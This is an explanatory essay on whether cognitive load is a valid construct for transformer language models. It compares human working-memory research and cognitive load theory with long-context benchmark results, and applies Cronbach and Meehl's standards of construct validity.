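# Is "cognitive load" a meaningful construct for transformer language models?

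## What is cognitive load in people, and what does a transformer keep while it works?

In psychology, cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep available and use at one time. Researchers now also apply the term to large language models, because these models often do worse when their input is long, cluttered or full of competing tasks. In a typical example, *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) attributes failures in multi-step reasoning to irrelevant text overloading the model's "working memory".

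People under cognitive load forget things. Someone who keeps six digits in mind while doing a sum will forget some of them. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, keeps every word of its input available until the answer is finished, yet its performance still falls as the demands grow. Perhaps the transformer runs short of something other than storage, or perhaps the resemblance to human load is only superficial.

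### How much people can hold

The best-known estimate comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard, and the number depends little on how much information each item carries. In one experiment he describes, people could repeat about nine binary digits and about five words drawn from a set of a thousand, although each word carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, meaning familiar units, however much information each one carries. Someone who learns to rename binary digits in threes (101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0) turns a string of 18 into a string of six. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced such schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

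Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that grouping and silent rehearsal inflate the figure of seven. When experimenters block both, for instance by making people repeat a single word while the list is presented, estimates fall to three to five chunks. He defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to anything else in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve chunks to someone who sees only letters and four to someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. So an experimenter can't state a person's capacity without knowing what that person already knows.

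### The dual-task method

Memory span only measures how well people repeat lists. In *Working Memory*, Baddeley and Hitch (1974) asked whether reasoning uses the same limited store. They tested this by filling the store while people reasoned. This is the dual-task method, in which a person does two tasks together and researchers measure how much worse they perform on each than when doing it alone.

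Their students read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", saw the letters AB, and pressed a key for true or false. Holding one or two extra letters in memory made no reliable difference to their speed. With six letters, the result depended on the instructions. Twelve students who tried to do both tasks well slowed only from 3.27 to 3.46 seconds, but they recalled 3.7 of the six letters, compared with 5.5 without the reasoning task in between. Another twelve, whose reasoning times counted only if their recall was perfect, recalled 5.0 letters but slowed from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. Reasoning times alone would have shown a load effect only in the second group.

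In the next experiment, the students took 2.79 seconds to reason in silence, 3.13 while repeating "the", 3.22 while repeatedly counting to six, and 4.27 while repeating six random digits. Storing the digits therefore caused most of the delay, and speaking caused only a little. The digits also slowed difficult sentences (passives and negatives) more than easy ones, as one would expect if storage and reasoning use the same resource. Error rates were much less informative, at 10.3% with the digits, 10.6% with "the" and 8.1% in silence.

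This founding evidence for what can be called the load account, the view that different demands draw on one limited capacity, is weaker than it looks. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (2024), Hitch, Allen and Baddeley describe the interference from a full memory load as "moderate but far from catastrophic". They had inferred from this that short-term storage is only one part of working memory, and they added a "central executive" that directs attention and has its own limited capacity. They first proposed that the executive divides this capacity between storage and processing, but they now report that early dual-task studies gave little support for that trade-off.

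### Why the limit exists

Psychologists have three main explanations. Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, compared them against a common set of findings.

According to the decay explanation, memory traces fade within seconds unless the person rehearses them. Support for this once came from the finding that people seemed to hold about as many words as they could say aloud in two seconds. But when experimenters control for the complexity of the words, the time needed to rehearse them has no effect on recall. People also remember only two or three visual objects even when they are tested immediately, before the traces have had time to fade. Oberauer and colleagues call decay untenable, at least for verbal material. Hitch and colleagues, whose original model included decay, now treat the matter as unresolved.

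A second explanation is a shared resource, a limited quantity that a person can divide among items and operations, so that more for one leaves less for the others. This is closest to the everyday idea of load. Oberauer and colleagues warn that the term "resource" often only renames the fact that performance is limited, so they consider only versions precise enough to make predictions. These versions remain candidates. They explain why longer lists are harder and why a second task hurts memory for the first, but they explain the effects of the type of item less well. Remembering locations impairs memory for digits only slightly, and sometimes not at all, which separate pools for spatial and verbal material could explain. But a list of letters followed by digits is also easier than an equally long list of letters, and those pools would not explain this because letters and digits are both verbal.

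The third candidate is interference, in which stored items disrupt one another. One form is confusion, where the cue for one item also brings up a neighbouring item, which is recalled instead. Another is superposition, where several patterns of activity overlap in the same units and distort one another. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on one word at a time. Errors rose with length, and nearly all of them were other words from the same list. People still knew which words they had heard but had lost track of where each one belonged.

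Oberauer and colleagues judge interference the best fit overall, though it has difficulties of its own. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that defenders of decay also accept interference, and that the dispute is over whether decay exists as well. The important point for language models is that a person can show every sign of "limited capacity" without any quantity running out.

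### Load as a property of tasks

In the 1980s, the Australian educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to work out what the limit on working memory means for teaching. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* defines cognitive load as the total working memory resources that a learning task requires, and treats it as the sum of the load from two sources.

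A pupil is told that three pencils cost 45 pence and asked what seven cost. The pupil has to work out the price of one (15 pence), remember it, and multiply it by seven to get 105 pence. These steps depend on one another, so the pupil can't deal with them separately, and the demand they make is intrinsic load. If the textbook prints the price in a table and the number of pencils in a caption on the next page, with the shop's opening hours in between, the arithmetic is the same, but the pupil must also remember "three for 45" while looking for the seven. This additional demand is extraneous load.

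Many versions of the theory add germane load, the working memory resources a person uses to deal with the intrinsic load and so to learn. For the pencils, this might be the effort of noticing that "find the price of one first" works for all such problems. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga has argued that germane load is essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load and may be redundant, and *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* uses only intrinsic and extraneous load. Leaving out germane load also makes sense for language models, because their weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same while they answer.

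Intrinsic and extraneous load add up, so clutter should do the most harm when the problem is already hard, much as remembering digits interfered most with difficult sentences in Baddeley and Hitch's experiments. But the theory provides no unit for adding the two loads. Prior knowledge also lowers intrinsic load, so the same problem about pencils makes different demands on a seven-year-old and an accountant. Load is a construct, a property that researchers can only infer from a pattern of measurements, and its use has to be justified even for people.

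### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes in text and produces a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The model first turns each token in the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and every token in the text has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs another forward pass for the new token.

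Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on every token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and nothing else in the model does. It consists of many heads running in parallel, each with weights of its own. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current token is compared with the key of every token up to that point, and a good match means that more of that token's value flows to the current one. The head turns the matches into attention weights with a function called softmax:

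$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The sum runs over token $i$ and every token before it.

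Suppose the text so far is "Anna lost it", with one token per word, and one attention head at "it" has scores (the quantities inside the exponentials) of 2 for "Anna", 1 for "lost" and 0 for "it". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and sums them, and the result goes into the residual stream at "it". The weights always sum to one, so if these scores stay the same, any further token reduces the weight on "Anna". The attention-dilution account of long-context failure starts from this fact.

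A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values don't change when new text arrives. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The dot product alone does not reflect word order, so designers add a position encoding. Most current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens.

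Baddeley and Hitch found that load mainly slowed people down. A transformer puts easy and hard tokens through the same number of layers, and it can spend longer on a problem only by writing more tokens before it answers. Load in a transformer would therefore have to be measured by its errors or by the length of its written working.

### Where a model's working memory might be

Oberauer and colleagues define working memory as the system that holds mental representations available for processing. At least three parts of a transformer fit that description, and they differ considerably in size. The sizes below are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

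The context window is the most obvious candidate for a transformer's working memory. Its maximum is fixed, at 8,192 tokens for this model and far more for recent ones, and the text inside it grows as the task goes on. It is more like a page on a desk than something a person holds in mind. Cowan excludes experiments in which the material stays visible during recall, because people can then look again and refresh their memory. By that rule, a model with the text in its context isn't taking a memory test. But a limit could still apply to material that stays visible. Oberauer and colleagues see reasons to think that the human limit also covers how much of the visible environment a person can make available for processing at once.

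The cached keys and values are a second candidate. In Llama 3 8B, the cache grows by 65,536 numbers per token, reaching more than 500 million for a full window. In the standard design, new entries don't overwrite old ones, though some newer designs discard or compress old entries to save memory. The standard cache also has no counterpart to human-style decay, and the nearest thing to it is the effect of distance through the position encoding. Interference can still occur, because a larger cache holds more keys that might match a query by accident.

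That leaves the activations at the current token, the numbers in its residual stream during a forward pass. There are 4,096 of them at each layer, whether the context holds ten tokens or eight thousand. Whatever the heads fetch from the cache for the next token has to fit into that vector along with what is already there. If a task needs several facts at once, their patterns share the same numbers, and this sharing produces superposition in models of human memory. The vector therefore seems the most natural place to look for a working-memory limit. But its fixed size doesn't show that a model ever reaches such a limit in practice, and a model can spread intermediate results over many tokens, particularly when it writes out its reasoning.

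People who write about a model's "working memory" don't always say which of these they mean. Adapala describes compressing the key-value cache as a way to extend working memory, but defines overload by the share of attention weight that goes to irrelevant tokens. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) defines working memory by its function, as whatever manages workspace information during a single task. A claim that working memory is "limited" could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

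### Asking a model about its values

Most tests of load in models use questions with a right answer. A value probe is instead a question used to find out what values a model states. An experimenter might have a model work through 50,000 tokens of software repair and then ask, "Is it worse to tell a user a comforting lie, or to hurt them with the truth?" For a baseline, the experimenter would ask the same question in an otherwise empty context.

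This looks like a dual-task experiment with the repair as the load, but there are two complications. First, the model's preference for honesty could come from training or from an instruction at the start of the prompt. A trained preference is in the weights, so there is no sentence in the context for the model to miss, whereas an instruction is a sentence that now has 50,000 tokens after it. Second, the content of the repair log could affect the answer. If a customer in the log begs the support team not to send any more bad news, that message might shift the answer, and it might do so just as readily if the log were a page long.

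## What would show that load is a real property of a model?

Suppose the model does give a different answer about comforting lies after those 50,000 tokens of software repair. Someone who says it was "under cognitive load" could mean any of three things. They could mean that performance falls as demands rise, which is a description. They could mean that different demands draw on one limited capacity, which is a functional claim and the load account. Or they could mean that this capacity is limited for the same reason as in people, which is a claim of shared mechanism and the most ambitious of the three.

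The descriptive claim can be true without the functional claim, and the functional claim can be true without the shared-mechanism claim. Suppose a model plans delivery routes from written orders and gets 95% of the routes right with three orders but only 70% with twelve. That drop is enough for the descriptive claim. The experimenters then have the model count the fragile parcels while it plans. If the count is accurate and the route scores stay at 95% and 70%, there is no sign that the two tasks share a limited capacity. If counting instead lowers route accuracy by 2 points with three orders and 20 points with twelve, and other unrelated tasks have similar effects, the results would support the functional claim but wouldn't show why the capacity is limited. Perhaps the model is limited because each attention head spreads a fixed total of attention weight over more tokens, whereas people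 are limited mostly because they lose track of which item belongs where. The shared-mechanism claim would then be false. That claim is also hard to test, because psychologists haven't settled on the mechanism in people.

### Construct validity

No one can check an anxiety test against a person's true level of anxiety, because there is no independent measure of it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out what can justify such a test anyway.

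They imagine a Test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. So the tester collects more results. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class, vocational aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

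Psychologists now use the term convergent evidence for agreement between measures that should agree, and discriminant evidence for the lack of a relation between measures that should be unrelated. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies these standards to tests of sexism, racism and morality in models, and notes that consistent scores are necessary for validity but don't establish it.

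The correlations count as evidence only because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of expected relations a nomological network, and at least some of the relations must involve things people can observe. The network can start with only a few relations. Temperature began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. Mercury columns tracked that feeling, observers agreed on the readings, and the readings made other regularities simpler to state, such as the melting points of materials. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then people no longer used the feeling as the standard. So the vagueness of "load" in a model at present doesn't rule it out as a real property.

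The nomological network must make predictions that could turn out false, though. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. Researchers may revise the theory, but they then need fresh data to test the revision, because they may have fitted it to the results they already had. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A model may therefore fail standards that many human tests have never been held to.

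### Three tests for the load account

If the load account is right, demands that have little in common should trade off against each other. Say a model answers 96% of questions correctly, 92% when it also has to keep track of six account codes, and 90% when the questions contain nested negatives. If the two demands cause errors independently, accuracy with both should be about 86% (0.92 × 0.90 ÷ 0.96). If they draw on a shared capacity, it should be clearly lower. The experimenter has to score the codes as well as the questions, since Baddeley and Hitch's students could protect one task at the expense of the other. A control condition should replace the codes with neutral filler of the same length. The demands should also be dissimilar, because two lists of account codes could interfere with each other without any shared capacity.

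A defender of the load account can always explain a null result by saying that the capacity wasn't full yet. Experimenters can prevent this by raising each demand until it harms performance by itself, and only then combining them.

Load should also be distinct from difficulty and length. A question about the mayor of an obscure town may be hard because the model's weights don't contain the answer, in which case removing clutter from the context won't help. Load theory makes the same distinction for people. Sweller (2023), in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, gives the example of learning foreign vocabulary, which can be difficult because there are so many words, but puts little load on working memory because each word can be learned separately. He attributes load to element interactivity, the extent to which a person has to process several elements together. Two prompts of 5,000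 tokens should therefore differ in load if one requires a model to combine eight facts and the other requires it to find one.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to bound this kind of overlap. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. By the same calculation, if a load score correlated 0.9 with the number of tokens in the prompt, at most 19% of its reliable variation could reflect anything other than prompt length.

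Finally, a measure of load should predict results that weren't used to define it. Researchers might estimate the capacity of ten models from arithmetic problems, then predict which will lose the most accuracy when debugging code in a cluttered context. This requirement rules out some definitions. Adapala, for instance, defines "context saturation" as the degradation that occurs when irrelevant text overwhelms a model's attention. Under this definition, the degradation can't be evidence of saturation unless researchers also measure saturation another way, such as by the share of attention weight on irrelevant tokens.

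### The dispute over load in psychology

Cognitive load theory has had the same problem with people. de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, reviewed the field's 35 most cited articles and some newer ones. In many of the studies, researchers tested learners after the lesson and concluded from low scores that the load must have been high, without measuring load itself.

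Germane load, the "good" load that comes from learning itself, made the reasoning even harder to test, because researchers could call a high load germane if learners did well and extraneous if they did badly. De Jong describes a finding that students who practiced on more varied problems reported a higher load and did better on new problems. Load theorists said the extra load was germane. In another study, on troubleshooting a distillery, students with varied problems also did better but reported no extra load. De Jong concluded that the theory was hard or even impossible to falsify.

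Sweller (2018), in *Measuring cognitive load*, concedes that in the 1980s load was "an assumed rather than a measured construct". Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, say that many early experiments made no attempt to compare load directly, and that researchers took the expected effects on learning as support for cognitive load theory. They defend this by saying that the theory predicted those effects and that randomized trials could have contradicted it. *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research* found 16 articles that directly tested the theory in several educational psychology journals in 2020 and 2023, and all but two used experimental or intervention designs. This answers the charge that the theory predicts nothing, but it doesn't show that load is why the predictions came true, because a lesson can work better for many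 reasons.

Some of the predictions also failed. Sweller says these failures helped the theory grow, and that its "continual adaptation to new data is one of its primary virtues". The education commentator Stephen Downes replies that if theories simply adapt to disconfirming data, one has to wonder whether they are provable at all. Who is right depends on how researchers adapted the theory. Load theory had predicted that people learn better from a diagram with spoken text than from one with written text, and some experiments found the opposite. Leahy and Sweller reproduced the reversal in 2011 and suspected that the spoken passages were too long, since speech disappears as soon as one hears it. When they ran a second experiment with much shorter passages, the original effect came back. Cronbach and Meehl ask for this sort of fresh test, which relabelling load as germane after seeing the scores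 does not provide.

Researchers have since tried to measure load separately from learning, mostly by asking people. The usual scale, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992, has a single question about mental effort with nine possible answers. De Jong found versions with 5 to 100 points, some of which asked about difficulty instead of effort. The ratings also can't be compared between studies. In one study, the group that learned best rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while in another the group that learned worst gave 2.5. De Jong also lists 14 studies in which groups performed differently but reported similar loads. Since nobody knows which rating corresponds to a full working memory, the scale can't show that anyone was overloaded.

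Sweller (2018) replies that learners have repeatedly given lower ratings on the scale to lesson designs meant to reduce load, and that these designs also raised test scores. He accepts that learners may be unable to tell the types of load apart, since a pupil who doesn't realize that a textbook is badly laid out will blame the subject. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) examined four questionnaires that try to separate the types. People answered them consistently, and their answers were related to learning roughly as the theory predicts, but the correlations between the types of load partly contradicted the theory. A later meta-analysis, *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), found that people's ratings of effort relate only indirectly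 to what they learn.

Of the three types of load, germane load has the weakest support. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, notes that theorists added it for theoretical reasons, not because any results required it. If germane load simply replaces extraneous load when a lesson improves, total load should stay the same, but many studies found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues therefore no longer treat germane load as a separate type of load. Krieglstein and colleagues' results, however, seem to support keeping all three types.

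Some of this is easier with models than with people. An experimenter can give the same model the same question a thousand times under different demands, with no memory of earlier trials, which is impossible with a pupil. Rating scales are also less necessary, because a secondary task can measure the demands of the main one. De Jong says secondary tasks have an advantage over questionnaires for people too, because they measure load as it occurs.

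Another of his objections does apply to models. In ordinary life people take notes or do one part of a problem at a time, so their working memory rarely overflows, and many load experiments get their effects by forbidding this. A model that writes out its reasoning is also taking notes. If a trade-off appears only when the model has to answer immediately, it might be weak evidence of how the model behaves in a long task with no limit on how much it can write.

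### Should models take tests designed for people?

Many of the ready-made measures of working memory are tests designed for humans. *Position* (2025) argues against interpreting models' scores on such tests as measures of human traits. Test designers fit the scoring and interpretation to a particular human population, and outside that population the scores may mean something else. The missing condition is measurement invariance, which requires that two test-takers with the same amount of a trait get the same scores, apart from chance, whichever group they belong to.

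A score of eight on a digit-span test is evidence about a person's working memory but not about a model's, because the model can copy the digits from its context. *Position* recommends building tests specifically for AI.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* for adapting the methods of human testing to models. Models have stable tendencies that matter to users, such as giving way to a confident user who is wrong, and researchers can measure these without assuming that the model has a human-like mind. An accuracy score alone hides too much, because a wrong answer might come from missing knowledge, a misread task or a misleading cue. They accept that their approach must meet the usual standards of reliability and construct validity, and they want probes that change from one test to the next instead of a fixed list of questions.

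The two positions are closer than they sound, since both reject taking a human score at face value. For questions about load, the experimental design is the part worth borrowing, because comparing a model's performance with and without a second task requires no human norms. This comparison can support the functional claim, but it can't establish that the mechanism is the same as in humans.

Even a well-designed test can mislead if its other demands hide the ability it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which many students misread the questions, so a low score no longer implies poor mathematical ability. Similarly, if a model misunderstands the instructions for an N-back task (in which the test-taker says whether each item matches the one a set number of steps earlier), its score can partly reflect comprehension rather than memory. Researchers can check for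 this with an easy version that uses the same instructions. If the model fails that too, its score on the hard version can't reveal a limit on load. Two of the small models in Adapala's benchmark scored 0% without any clutter, so adding clutter could not lower their scores.

Test material the model saw in training causes the opposite error. Classic psychological tests are all over the internet, and a model may reproduce a familiar answer without doing the work the question is meant to require. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to keep the theoretical purpose of a human test but not its wording, and to write parallel forms that pose the same problem in different words. If a model does much better on one form than another, it is probably retrieving the answer from training.

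Memorizing a problem can inflate a model's score, and it may also lower the load, as prior knowledge lowers intrinsic load in people. Adding clutter to the problem might then do no harm. Sweller admits that element interactivity can only be estimated in people, because nobody knows exactly what a given learner has in long-term memory. Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data face much the same difficulty. They can reduce it by generating new items, for instance by keeping the structure of a published puzzle and replacing its names, numbers and setting. They can then check that clutter does about the same damage to every version.

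## What happens to a model's performance as its context grows?

Much of the discussion of cognitive load in models relies on tests that lengthen the input. Lengthening an input usually changes its content too, so it matters what the experimenters added.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search program had picked as relevant to the question but which didn't answer it. The researchers then varied the answer passage's position in the list and kept everything else the same.

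Given 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% when it was in the tenth, and 63.2% when it was in the last. Accuracy forms a U when plotted against the answer's position. The model got 56.1% right with no passages, using only what it had learned in training, so it did slightly worse with the answer in the middle of 20 passages than with no passages. A version with a context window four times as large scored almost the same.

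Anthropic's Claude-1.3 hardly showed the U, since its accuracy varied by only about four points with position. But its accuracy still fell as passages were added, from 76.1% with the answer passage alone to 62.9% at its best position among 10 passages and 59.9% at its best among 30. Most of that drop, 13 points, came with the first nine distractors, and the next twenty lowered accuracy by only three more. The search program had ranked those first nine as the most relevant, which suggests that distractors' resemblance to the answer reduced accuracy more than length did. When Liu and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, every model scored higher, though position still mattered.

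Their other task had almost no language in it. The model was given a list of up to 300 pairs of long random codes and had to return the code paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect even at 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens. The larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was at the worst position in the list, but it got every answer right when the researchers put the code to look up both before and after the list. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages barely helped.

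People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues thought the resemblance was perhaps surprising, because attention can in principle reach any token in the context. In their tests with 20 passages, however, only the two larger Llama 2 models showed the U, while the smallest favored only the end of the input. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

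### Context rot

By 2025, leading models had nearly perfect scores on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long unrelated text and ask about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) argues that this test is too easy, because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out the relevant pieces of text so that a model doesn't have to read everything, so it benefits if customers believe long contexts are unreliable. But it released its code and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

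In one experiment, the question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the haystack was a set of Paul Graham's essays. Chroma wrote eight versions of the needle, some closer in meaning to the question than others. The better models did well with all eight in short inputs. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles further in meaning from the question. Chroma also tried 11 positions for the needle and found no notable difference between them, whereas Liu and colleagues did find one.

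This is about as close as Chroma gets to varying only length, because the question and the needle stay the same. But Chroma wrote the needles to match a common theme of the haystack, which was writing, so a longer haystack also contained more text on the needle's subject. When Chroma hid needles about an unrelated subject in the essays, models found them more easily. In a haystack of research papers, the needle's subject made little difference.

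Chroma then added distractors such as "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The same number of distractors also lowered accuracy more in longer haystacks. When they failed, Claude models often answered that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer.

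Another experiment kept the length fixed and changed only the order of the sentences. On average, all 18 models did better with the shuffled text, even though a stray sentence about a classmate might seem easier to spot in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for this, and the number of tokens alone can't explain it because the length didn't change.

The remaining two experiments changed length and content together. Chroma's conversation test used 306 questions about earlier chats between a user and an assistant. The model saw either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and letting models reason before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap. The full history also contained some misleading passages, and the model had to find the relevant parts before it could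 use them. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. A low score on this test therefore partly reflects how sure a model has to be before it answers.

In the last experiment, models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one odd word somewhere in the sequence, such as a single "apples" among thousands of "apple". All the models got worse as the sequence grew. At 5,000 words, for example, the small model Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. But the experiment can't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of writing more, because a longer sequence also takes more writing, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes, and each mistake becomes part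 of the text it is continuing from.

### Scores in 2026

In September 2025, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced a Stanford leaderboard with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Recent models had not yet mastered many of its tasks. By early 2026, according to the newsletter article *The million token models*, five leading models offered context windows of a million tokens but differed greatly in how well they used them.

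Models are usually compared on a test called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight poems about rain. This is harder than a needle-in-a-haystack test because the other seven poems are distractors. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, reports the scores that Google and Anthropic published for the eight-request version. OpenAI gives its own scores for that version in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model.

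| Model | Scores published | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 128,000 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 million | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% |
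| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 256,000–512,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |

Models have improved greatly on this kind of test since 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost track of a passage among 3,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra almost always picks the right one of eight near-duplicates among several hundred thousand. The commentator Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long context, which seems right for this kind of test. Astra's performance also means that Gemini 3 Pro's steep decline can't be an inevitable result of reading a million tokens.

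Other tasks still show a decline. In GraphWalks, the input is a list of links between thousands of randomly named points. In the harder version, the model follows the links outward step by step from one point, while in the easier version it only names the points that link directly to a given point. Agentpedia, a website that summarizes Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the developer's report on a model's tests), reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the harder version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On the easier version, it scored 97.5 at a million. The model could evidently still read the links at that length, so its difficulty was in following them step by step. Length alone doesn't explain the drop from 91.1 to 79.4, however, because a longer input also contains a larger network to search.

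How well Claude Opus 4.6 handles long contexts depends heavily on the test. It scored 76% on MRCR at a million tokens. On the harder GraphWalks task, with inputs between 256,000 and a million tokens, it scored 38.7%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026. On the same task, the newer Mythos Preview scored 80.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%.

### Two studies that found less decline

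Coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) added a trivial rule to that file, telling the agent to begin every function it wrote with the comment "// @tracked". The study covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When McMillan placed the rule at five positions in a 250-line file, the agent followed it between 61.8% and 67.7% of the time, with no sign that it did so more often when the rule was near the start or end than in the middle. Neither lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines nor adding a second file that contradicted the rule had a clear effect.

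McMillan points out that 250 lines are only two or three thousand tokens and that the U-shaped curve usually appears in much longer contexts. But GPT-3.5-Turbo showed it at 3,000 tokens, so the short file probably isn't the whole reason. Newer models may be less prone to it. The agent also reads and writes much more text after the file, which may matter. By the time it writes its tenth function, lines 2 and 250 are both far back, so the experiment varied the rule's position in the file much more than its position in the context. The study also couldn't rule out position effects smaller than about six points.

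Compliance did fall during sessions. With each additional function, the odds that the agent followed the rule fell by 5.6% on average. At a steady rate, compliance of 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. McMillan noticed this decline only while analyzing the data, and it was far from steady. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files (reusable parts of a page) dropped from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth on. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. The context was just as long when the agent wrote those files, so length alone can't account for the drop.

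In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found less forgetting in long conversations than they expected. They gave each model 12 facts at the start, such as a project's codename, and then sent it 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text in every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200. When a user message tried to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

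This is weaker evidence against forgetting than it seems. The models kept summarizing the conversation, and GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word, so a recent copy was nearly always near the end of the context. Ma and Liu also only assumed that DeepSeek's window held the whole conversation. Even if the opening had dropped out, the summaries could have preserved the facts. The experiment does show that a model can handle a very long and messy context if it keeps rewriting the information it needs.

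### What an explanation has to cover

Any account of these results, whether or not it mentions load, has to fit four facts:

- Performance can fall when the window is nearly empty. Twenty passages took up about 3% of the window in one version of Claude-1.3, and its accuracy was still 16 points below what it managed with the answer passage alone. Lack of room can't be the cause.
- Position sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes not at all, and where it does matter the curve isn't always a U.
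- Content matters even at a fixed length. Similar passages do more harm than random ones, and coherent essays do more harm than the same sentences shuffled.
- Models with the same advertised window can differ by 50 points on one test, and a single model can do well on one long task and badly on another. If there is a limited capacity behind this, its size depends heavily on the model, and some tasks use far more of it than others of the same length.

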